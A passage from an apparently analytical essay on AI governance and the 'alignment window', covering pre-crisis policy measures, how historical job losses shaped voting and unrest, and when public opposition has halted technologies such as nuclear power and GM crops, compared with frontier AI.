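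On this view, the greatest danger of a crisis is that something irreversible happens while the government is distracted. For example, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) spread around the world, Congress couldn't recall them, even if it restored the regulator's budget three years later.

### What to put in place beforehand

Automatic income support, such as benefits that last longer whenever unemployment rises, would leave legislators more time for other problems because it doesn't need a new vote each time. The United States already has a limited program of this kind, but it would miss many of the people AI seems to be affecting first. Graduates who haven't found a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they haven't worked enough, and a fall in hiring might not raise the unemployment rate enough to extend anyone's benefits.

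In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wider set of measures. One is wage insurance, which would pay people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. An analyst whose salary fell from $80,000 to $60,000, a drop of the size Michael Webb describes as typical after a plant closure, would receive $20,000 a year. Amodei also suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labor falls permanently, long-term income support for a large part of the workforce. He would fund this support by taxing the companies concerned or raising capital gains tax.

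Taxing capital more heavily would help with the wage-tax problem if AI makes its owners rich, but it would raise little if AI disappoints investors, because capital gains disappear in a crash. A tax on profits would raise nothing from a laboratory that is losing money, as OpenAI is. A government worried about both kinds of crash would want several sources of revenue and enough room to borrow for a few years.

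Evaluators need funding that doesn't depend on the annual budget. Banks fund the FDIC through their insurance premiums, and AI companies could pay for testing similarly, though their fees should not depend on that year's earnings. Independent funding offers only partial protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. A hostile or chaotic administration can also weaken an agency without touching its budget, as CAISI's trouble keeping a director illustrates.

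Standing legal powers would save the most time. Amodei wants rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's. He would require qualified outsiders to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favoritism. These protections would matter even more if CAISI's officials answered to the White House.

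His proposal came from Anthropic, a company it would regulate, and some people distrust Anthropic's motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to obtain regulations that would serve its interests. Strict testing could be easier for a rich laboratory to afford than for a new one. That is a reason to design the fees and thresholds carefully, but the tests could still be necessary.

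Amodei and Barnett disagree more seriously about when the government should be able to intervene. The main power Amodei proposes applies to deployment. Barnett argues that governments would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because a company could use one to automate research without releasing it, and containing it would mean monitoring far more computers. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but doesn't want to write them into law yet. He argues that laws written too early tend to impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. This is a reasonable worry, and Anthropic has had the same problem with its own voluntary rules. But he also says that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could become as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. If he is right about both,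 waiting until the danger is clear could leave no time to pass a new law, even without a recession.

As a partial solution, IFP suggests that CAISI write guidelines now for a period of extremely rapid progress. The guidelines would specify which risks are unacceptable, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how companies should move staff and compute into safety work if they cross a threshold. Nobody would have to follow the guidelines exactly, since the main benefit would come from government and industry having planned together. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the laboratories so that they could see developments before companies announced them.

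Barnett's preparations mostly involve monitoring AI development. Governments would locate AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents. They could also station permanent inspectors at laboratories, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. These measures would not slow AI by themselves, so they should be easier to pass than a halt. They would be most useful in a crisis if legislators had also authorized a specific official in advance to order a laboratory to stop, because that official could then act within days without needing a majority in a divided Congress.

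## How job loss turns into votes, protest and unrest

People who lose their jobs to machines don't reliably turn against the machines. English farm workers smashed threshing machines in 1830, but after 2000 the American districts that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and limits on machines were hardly an issue. People may be more likely to blame AI for its effects than they were to blame factory robots, because many already worry about AI. But the loss of factory jobs took about a decade to change who won seats in Congress, and the alignment window may be much shorter.

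### How lost factory jobs changed votes

The best-studied modern case began when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Chinese competition then put entire American industries, such as textiles and furniture, under pressure (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*). China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010.

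Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) tested whether the places that suffered most also voted differently in *Importing Political Polarization?*. They measured how fast Chinese imports grew in each industry and weighted this by the industry's share of local jobs. They counted only growth that came from China's rising ability to export, so that changes in American demand wouldn't distort the result.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, used a similar method to study industrial robots. They tested whether, among 3,108 American counties, those more exposed to new robots between 2011 and 2015 moved further towards Donald Trump in 2016. Local economic trouble could have affected both robot adoption and votes, so they also predicted each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1980.

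*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to robots, because robots may already have pushed them out of a better one. So the study estimated exposure from each voter's skills and demographics, the jobs common in their region before robots spread, and the pace of robot adoption in their country.

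The table compares places or people at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th.

| Study | Outcome | Extra change or support with high exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002–2010 | 11.8 percentage points |
| Autor and colleagues | Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | About 1 point |
| Frey and colleagues | Republican share of the presidential vote, 2012–2016 | About 0.9 points |
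| Anelli and colleagues | Voting for a radical-right party | 3.5 points, when average support was about 5% |

In 2016, Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan by less than one percentage point each, so almost anything that moved a few votes in those states was decisive. Autor and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won all three, and with them the presidency, if the China shock had been half as large. Frey and colleagues calculate that she would have won the same three states if the use of robots had hardly grown. Both calculations could be right, but neither shows that trade or robots were the main reason Trump won.

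The evidence on robots is also weaker than the evidence on trade. When Frey and colleagues predicted American exposure to robots from robot adoption in Europe and compared counties within the same state, their estimate became too imprecise to be useful.

Job loss pushed some places to the right and others to the left. Exposure to Chinese imports helped conservative Republicans in counties where most residents were white, and liberal Democrats elsewhere. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of county. The Republican share of the total House vote barely changed, and the party seems to have gained seats by doing better in close races.

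### What those voters wanted

Autor and colleagues cite research showing that legislators from districts exposed to trade became more likely to support protectionist bills, regardless of party.

Voters who lost out to robots were not offered limits on automation. In his 2016 campaign, Trump barely mentioned technology and promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which machines had taken. Yet 58% of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey, cited by Frey and colleagues, wanted to limit how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

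In Europe, the radical-right parties that gained from automation campaigned mostly on immigration. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the decline of labor unions may partly explain why the reaction took this form. A union can tell its members that machines are the problem and bargain over their use, but someone who loses a job without a union has to look elsewhere for an explanation.

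The delay between job losses and the political response is more worrying for anyone hoping that backlash will extend the alignment window. Exposure to Chinese imports had little effect on which party won House seats until 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. The United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, long after the fastest growth in imports had ended. Voters eventually got limits on the imports that had hurt them, but too late to save most of the jobs. AI could displace workers faster and more visibly, which would probably shorten the delay, though elections would still come only every few years.

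### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, mostly in the first two years. Their demands differed by region. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire had worked with knitting frames for generations and mainly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods or hired people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. The Yorkshire workers who finished woolen cloth by hand wanted to keep out the machines that would replace them. They had first asked Parliament to enforce an old ban on one of these machines, but Parliament repealed the ban in 1809.

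Most of the workers couldn't vote. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected areas and made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. After Luddites attacked a mill and murdered a mill owner in Yorkshire, a special court in York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. Frey and colleagues argue that earlier rulers had often banned labor-saving machines because they feared unrest, and that Britain was the first country to consistently support mechanization.

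The violence won some knitters better pay for a while and may have delayed a few employers by a year or two, but it didn't stop mechanization. The number of gig mills in Yorkshire, which raised the nap on cloth, grew from about five in 1806 to 72 in 1817. The number of power looms in Britain grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833.

### The Swing riots

English farm workers had more success. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began a wave of more than 3,000 riots that spread across 45 counties, often in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". They demanded higher wages, better poor relief and the removal of the machines, and they attacked 514 machines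 in the second half of 1830.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They identified machines from farm advertisements in old newspapers and from agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their workers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, though they had been no calmer before.

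By this method, each extra recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots, while the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is this high partly because the records missed most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

Machines increased rioting about a third as much in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those further away, probably because workers near the towns could leave for other jobs. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. These comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth treat as suggestive, fit the idea that people riot when they lose their income quickly and have no other way to make a living.

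The army put down the riots, and the courts sentenced 252 people to death, though only 19 were executed. But many farmers had stopped using their machines, and some didn't bring them back for years. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. In *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the same study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article doesn't include this claim, so it deserves less weight than the result on riots. A local delay of several years seems likely, and a delay of decades is possible. The riots also frightened the ruling class, and some researchers credit them with helping to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

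Farm workers could delay the adoption of threshing machines because the machines stood in thousands of unguarded barns and saved each farmer only a modest amount. A frontier lab's chips are in a few guarded buildings and are worth billions of dollars, so a government would have much stronger reasons to protect them.

### Violence over AI so far

There have been isolated attacks and threats over AI, but nothing like the Swing riots. In June 2025, people burned several of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. That November, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers.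 Days later, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to prosecutors, the suspect had written about AI causing human extinction.

None of these incidents seems to have been revenge by a laid-off worker. The people AI has affected most so far are young graduates who never got an office job. They are spread across many cities and can usually find other work, even if it's worse, so they resemble the laborers near manufacturing towns more than those in remote villages. Unrest would be more likely if a recession brought on years of hidden displacement all at once.

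Further violence could easily help the laboratories politically. A government that wanted to avoid restricting AI could treat critics as a security problem, and peaceful campaigners would have to spend their time condemning attacks. Violence could also make laboratories more secretive, so outsiders would find it harder to notice that the alignment window was closing.

### What fear of AI makes people support

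Surveys suggest people want the government to act before they lose their jobs. In open-ended answers analyzed in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), 36.2% called for government regulation, while only 8.5% wanted a universal basic income. One respondent wanted the government to regulate AI "to limit as many job losses as possible".

Retraining is also popular. Vandenbroeck describes an experiment that asked some people about jobs lost to AI and others about jobs lost to offshoring. Respondents of all parties ranked retraining first and regulation of AI second.

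A poll of about 2,500 working-class American voters found that 73% worried about AI causing job losses, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. A campaigner quoted by The New Republic said that 70% to 80% supported measures such as mass retraining and benefits for people laid off because of AI. The progressive group Working Families Power commissioned the poll, so the results may be skewed in favor of its program, but the finding about job worries is consistent with the other surveys.

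Experiments give better evidence on the effects of fear itself. The economists Golin and Rauh told American workers about the risk that automation posed to their jobs. This made them more likely to say they would join a union, but had no effect on their plans to retrain or change occupation. People may support retraining as a policy without wanting to retrain themselves.

Using AI can change people's politics without making them afraid of it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment in which some of 1,041 British adults used generative AI. The users liked the technology more and felt no greater risk to themselves, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. One short experiment can't show whether such a change lasts. But it suggests that demands for more welfare spending could grow alongside enthusiasm for AI,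 in which case those demands wouldn't slow AI down.

Politicians have been slow to propose limits on AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker wanted, and checked a sample of the results against human judgements.

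In 5,317 speeches about AI, 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% were to provide training. Only 2.3% were forms of compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a shorter working week. The radical left was the only group of parties that mainly wanted restriction. Radical-right parties, which gained votes from people exposed to robots, talked about AI much as conservatives did, as an opportunity that their country shouldn't miss.

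Even the calls for restriction rarely concerned frontier AI development. The most common topic was protecting copyright, the media and creative work (36.1%), followed by safeguards against job loss (27.2%). A law that stopped publishers from replacing illustrators with AI would still let AI labs automate their own research.

Parliamentary speeches may lag behind public opinion, as Chueri and Törnberg acknowledge. Only about 0.6% of parliamentary speech in early 2026 was about AI and work, and parties could change position quickly if job losses became obvious. Opposition parties are already more critical of AI than governing ones, so voters anxious about AI have parties they can support. But a party that wins office on the issue may become more favorable to AI once it is responsible for economic growth.

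### Whether office workers would react differently

Many people expect lost office jobs to have a bigger political effect than lost factory jobs. Educated people vote and donate more, are used to being listened to, and belong to professions with influential lobbies. In an early example, film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from forcing them to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work.

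But office workers are badly placed to change election results in the United States. Many live in big cities that already elect Democrats by wide margins, where extra angry votes would flip few seats. Factory losses were concentrated in particular towns, so residents could see the damage and its cause. A graduate who never gets hired may blame AI, the economy or themselves. Young people also vote less than older workers, few of whom have lost jobs to AI so far.

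Losses of office jobs might also push politics in a different direction. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. If this pattern lasted, the backlash would probably favor unions and regulation more than the anti-immigration parties that gained support from the spread of robots. The pattern could change if AI affected more occupations that lean Republican or if a Republican leader took up the issue.

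Occupation may matter less than this argument assumes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 14,239 people, found no significant difference between managers, other office workers and manual workers in their preferences on governing AI, after accounting for income, education and other factors. Those preferences were much more closely tied to how risky people thought AI was. A programmer and a warehouse worker who both fear AI might therefore want similar policies.

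Money may not satisfy people who value work for its own sake. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, found that among these people, those who believed AI was harming jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about AI's political effects and wanted more redistribution. These are correlations, and pessimistic people may give pessimistic answers to every question. But if many professionals feel this way, governments would find it harder to placate them with benefits, which would help anyone trying to build a movement for limits on AI.

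No country has yet lost office jobs on the scale of the factory losses, so nobody can test the claim properly. The best guess is that office workers would organize sooner than factory workers did and ask more directly for limits on AI. Their votes would probably change fewer seats, at least in the United States.

### Why workers' leverage may fade

Workers can influence employers and governments partly because both need them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could end that need. They compare the result to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their people because they don't need their taxes. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them. Companies would have less reason to train or pay workers.

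Strikes would lose force first. Suppose a company earns $1 million a day and its staff walk out. If it can't operate without them, it loses $1 million a day. If AI can keep 80% of the business running, the company loses only $200,000 a day and can hold out about five times as long.

If the tasks that AI can't do are weak links, as Jones and Tonetti expect, the workers who do them could stop the whole business and might gain leverage for a time. For example, American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that restricts automation at East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. But such workers would be a shrinking group with good jobs, and they might not strike on behalf of people who had already lost theirs.

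People can vote whether or not an employer needs them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich democracies treat them very well because they vote. Norway manages its oil wealth for its citizens' benefit, and Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can prevent the curse. But they worry that elections may be less secure when a government no longer needs its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. The example of pensioners doesn't settle this, because they have always lived among working people whom the state did need.

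People could also act before their leverage disappears. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts in which humans gradually lose control to AI for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause conflict before the technology arrives, just as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. The criticism is fair, and the worry about jobs in 2026, while unemployment is low, supports it. But he doesn't show that the opposition would win or choose the right target.

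Most workers would probably lose leverage too slowly for it to matter much during the alignment window, since AI research is likely to be automated somewhat before mass job displacement. This loss would matter more in a slowdown lasting decades, when governments might have to keep a promise to a public they no longer needed.

Staff at the AI laboratories could slow frontier development more directly than anyone else by refusing to work on it, and many have already signed the statement calling for tools to manage its speed. They are also the people automated research would replace first. A mass walkout in 2026 could badly delay the next model, but once AI can run the research without them, a walkout might cause very little delay.

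## When public opposition has stopped a technology and when it has not

Public opposition has helped stop technologies that governments and large companies wanted, but mostly where the technology was also a poor investment. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops, human cloning, recombinant DNA and supersonic airliners all met strong opposition, with very different results. Frontier AI is vulnerable in some of the same ways, since a few companies build it with equipment that is hard to hide. But it already earns a lot of money, and several powerful countries want it.

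### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators imposed new safety rules that delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive, and American utilities started almost no new reactors for decades. But the industry was already in serious trouble before the accident, so public fear does not fully explain its decline. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979.

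Weak demand was probably the main reason. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35% more. They had put off 70 reactors by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which made it much more expensive to finance plants that take years to build before they earn anything.

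The accident still did the industry some harm. When a group of utilities dropped four planned reactors in January 1980, it blamed both political uncertainty after Three Mile Island and lower demand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The day four nuclear plants weren't built*. Opposition also made reactors more expensive over a longer period. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that rules and protests from about 1970 kept utilities from building enough plants to learn how to build them cheaply. It attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. That is probably too strong, because utilities caused some of the increase by starting construction with as little as 10% of the design finished.

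The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was much worse, and in some countries its effect is easier to see. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries and found that the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors each year after Chernobyl than before, with the largest fall in democracies. But they compare the years before 1986 with the years after, adjusting at most for national income or long-run trends, so their estimate includes the effects of almost everything else that changed. For example, American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, and a reactor often took ten years to build, so the number of American reactors would have stopped growing around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

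Engineers kept designing safer reactors but had few chances to build them, and the first of a new generation didn't open until 1996, in Japan. France kept building reactors into the 1990s, and China is building them now. Public opposition stopped nuclear power in some countries and slowed its improvement everywhere, though economics was also a major cause.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

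European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops grew quickly after 1996. That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Shipments of American GM soybeans reached European ports a few months later. Nobody had shown that the beans were harmful, but they offered shoppers no benefit, since the gains went to farmers and seed companies. Campaigners tore up field trials and pressured supermarkets, which began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

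The European Union approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. When approvals resumed, labeling rules made GM food hard to sell, and a German law made farmers pay if pollen from their GM crops contaminated a neighbor's harvest. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

Research in Europe declined because companies had no market to develop crops for. Applications for field trials fell by about three quarters within a few years of 1998, and in 2012 the chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina. But farmers elsewhere now grow GM crops on about 200 million hectares, and Europe imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed.

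The campaign interests people who want to pause AI because it beat large companies without a disaster to cite. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* draws on a survey of six historians. Its author, who has joined AI protests, is less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. If similar protests succeeded against AI, frontier research might move abroad, as BASF's GM research did. The protests would then not lengthen the alignment window much, because a dangerous model built in another country could still affect everyone.

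### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Politicians and religious leaders quickly called for a ban on cloning people. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement against it within a year, and Britain passed its own ban in 2001. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it wasn't binding and 34 countries voted against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person.

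It is hard to say how much the bans on human cloning achieved, because it was also a bad business. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died early or had serious defects. A clinic that tried to clone a person would have risked dead babies and lawsuits to serve very few customers, since in vitro fertilization (IVF) and donated eggs or sperm already helped most infertile couples.

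IVF had met similar moral objections in the 1970s, and the American government stopped funding research on it. But private clinics didn't need the government's money, the first IVF baby was healthy, and a great many couples wanted a child. Much of the opposition faded within about a decade.

The cloning bans mostly covered making cloned babies, so research on the technique continued. British scientists could get licenses to clone human embryos for medical research, an American team obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018. Anyone who wanted to clone a person today would have much better methods than those that produced Dolly. Similarly, if a ban covered only the deployment of AI, dangerous capabilities could keep improving inside laboratories.

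### Recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

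About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these rules into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them.

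None of this held the field back for long. Researchers bred a suitably weak strain of the bacterium, no accident occurred, and officials began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and had approval to sell it by 1982. Asilomar did not stop the technology, but its organizers had only wanted a short pause to make the research safer. Supporters of the alignment window want something similar.

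### Supersonic passenger flight

A plane that flies faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route. In 1964, the American government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms in about six months. Roughly a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. Campaigners also warned about airport noise and damage to the ozone layer. Congress cut off funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973.

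Britain and France had already built Concorde. Airlines had once held options on more than 70 of the planes, but only 14 entered service, all with the British and French national airlines. The overland ban took away many of the best routes, but Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter after the ban. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American customers, had dropped their options months before the ban took effect.

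Military supersonic flight continued because air forces cared more about speed than cost or noise. Government engineers also kept studying quieter designs. Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, 52 years after it began.

### What the successes had in common

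The table compares the cases on six conditions that could make opposition more effective. The entries for frontier AI are judgements, and people dispute most of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Human cloning | Recombinant DNA | Supersonic flight | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, after accidents | No | In animals | No | Yes, noise | Partly |
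| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Few skilled teams | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical choke point | Power plants | Fields and ports | Weak | Weak | Airports and airspace | Chips and data centers, for now |
| Good substitutes | Coal and gas | Ordinary crops | IVF | Few | Ordinary jets | For most customers |
| Small profits | Often | In Europe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rivals also stop | No | No | Mostly | Briefly | Mostly | Doubtful |
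| Result | Halted in some countries | Almost no cultivation | No known births | Short pause, then rapid growth | One small fleet | |

The clearest pattern in these five cases is that opposition had lasting success against the four technologies with small profits and good substitutes, but only a brief effect on recombinant DNA, which had neither. Visible harm helps opponents, but Europeans rejected GM crops without it. Five cases can't prove much, especially because researchers tend to study technologies that were stopped.

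Public opposition can also make a technology less profitable. Safety rules made reactors more expensive, and the ban on supersonic flight over land made Concorde less useful. In theory, taxes, liability and strict testing could make frontier AI less profitable too.

A technology can also be valuable to society without being profitable for anyone. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could offset global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with benefits around a thousand times larger by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose even research on it, and small campaign groups have stopped experiments. But no company could easily charge for a cooler planet, so this case is weak evidence that opposition could stop a product that earns billions.

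### How frontier AI compares

The money to be made from frontier AI is the main reason to doubt that opposition would stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in late 2026, but customers were already paying them billions of dollars a quarter. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, whereas the benefits of nuclear power take much longer to arrive. Politicians would therefore give up more in the short run by restricting AI than by restricting nuclear power. AI would resemble Concorde much more closely if a crash destroyed investors' hopes of profit.

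The availability of substitutes is more encouraging for people who want pacing. Most businesses could keep using existing models if governments held back the next ones, so their immediate losses would be small. But an older model isn't a good substitute for a laboratory that wants to automate its research, or for an army that expects its enemy to have a newer one.

The choke point may also be weaker than it was for nuclear power. AI Impacts notes that everyone can recognize a half-built reactor, while a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could tell the difference by checking how companies use their chips, but governments would first have to give them access.

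A bigger difference is that opponents of AI might need more complete success than opponents of nuclear power. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of reactors, so halving the number built greatly reduces it, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. AI Impacts points out that AI rules as effective as those for nuclear power could still be inadequate.

Most of the historical measures restricted deployment. They slowed research only where developers needed sales or experience with the finished product, as nuclear engineers and seed companies did. An AI laboratory can learn a lot from a model it never releases. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* suggested drug development as a closer comparison, because regulators control the research as well as the final product. A company can't test a new drug on people without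 permission, even if it has no plans to sell it.

### Whether rivals would stop too

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the most common objection to slowing AI, which is that someone else would build it anyway. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) likewise describes countries giving up strategically promising technologies that many people had considered inevitable.

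Lists like these can mislead when a technology had other problems. A reader of one such list doubted that social attitudes had held back the electric car, since batteries were poor until recently. But only some of Grace's examples need to hold up to show that restraint is possible, and human genetic engineering is a good one. Few countries pursue it, even without a global agreement to stop, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

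Grace also argues that countries may not be in an arms race. In her simplest model, a side loses one unit by building AI, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each side does better by building whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that any building causes a disaster in which each side loses ten units. If the rival holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the rival builds, building loses six and holding back loses ten. Each side now does best by matching the other, so an agreement to stop could hold if both believed in it.

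The result depends on the probability of disaster, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is negative once p is above 45%. Below 45%, the game is still an arms race. Above 90%, a side should hold back even if its rival builds. Grace says the numbers are made up, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the price of building AI. If each side lost 100 units in a disaster, two cautious rivals could agree to stop once p was above about 8%.

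Leaders would have to believe in the danger, though, and a government that put p at 2% would still race. States have also cheated on weapons agreements. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Grace is right that a race isn't inevitable, but frontier AI promises a larger military advantage to a country that keeps going alone than any of the five technologies in the table did.

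### Whether stigma could starve AI of people and money

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than formal rules. If people came to see AI as evil because it took their jobs, produced degrading pornography or helped terrorists, their disgust would spread to anyone connected with it, whom they would shun. Many AI researchers would leave, since they are used to high status and can easily find other well-paid work. Investors would sell, and a large company such as Microsoft might drop its AI business to protect its share price. Chip suppliers, banks and law firms would also stay away.

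Miller thinks legislation would follow, because politicians find it easier to ban something voters already condemn. Ordinary people would help enforce the law by reporting violations. If the stigma took hold in both the United States and China, a treaty would become possible too.

One reader objected that AI's short-term benefits were too large, and that companies could keep developing it in private more easily than nuclear engineers or geneticists, who need controlled materials or special laboratories, could continue their work. Another feared that people would recognize the threat to their jobs only shortly before AI could replace them. Others worried that AI would become a partisan issue, with half the country defending it because the other half attacked it. Miller agreed that this would be hard to avoid.

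Research on cooling the planet is probably the best test of Miller's argument. Stigma kept the subject small for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts. Stigma can hold back a small academic field, but it may collapse when one respected person defies it. Miller's examples, such as the study of genes and intelligence, are also academic fields that depend on grants and journals. AI companies, by contrast, have customers, and many thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

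Miller's argument is strongest on talent. A laboratory that lost a few dozen of its best researchers might fall behind by months, and many of those researchers already worry about what they are building. But this pressure, like a staff walkout, would have to come before AI took over the research. His argument is much weaker on money, because tobacco companies and arms makers have found investors despite decades of disapproval, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026 while hostility to AI was growing.

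### When opposition raises the risk it fears

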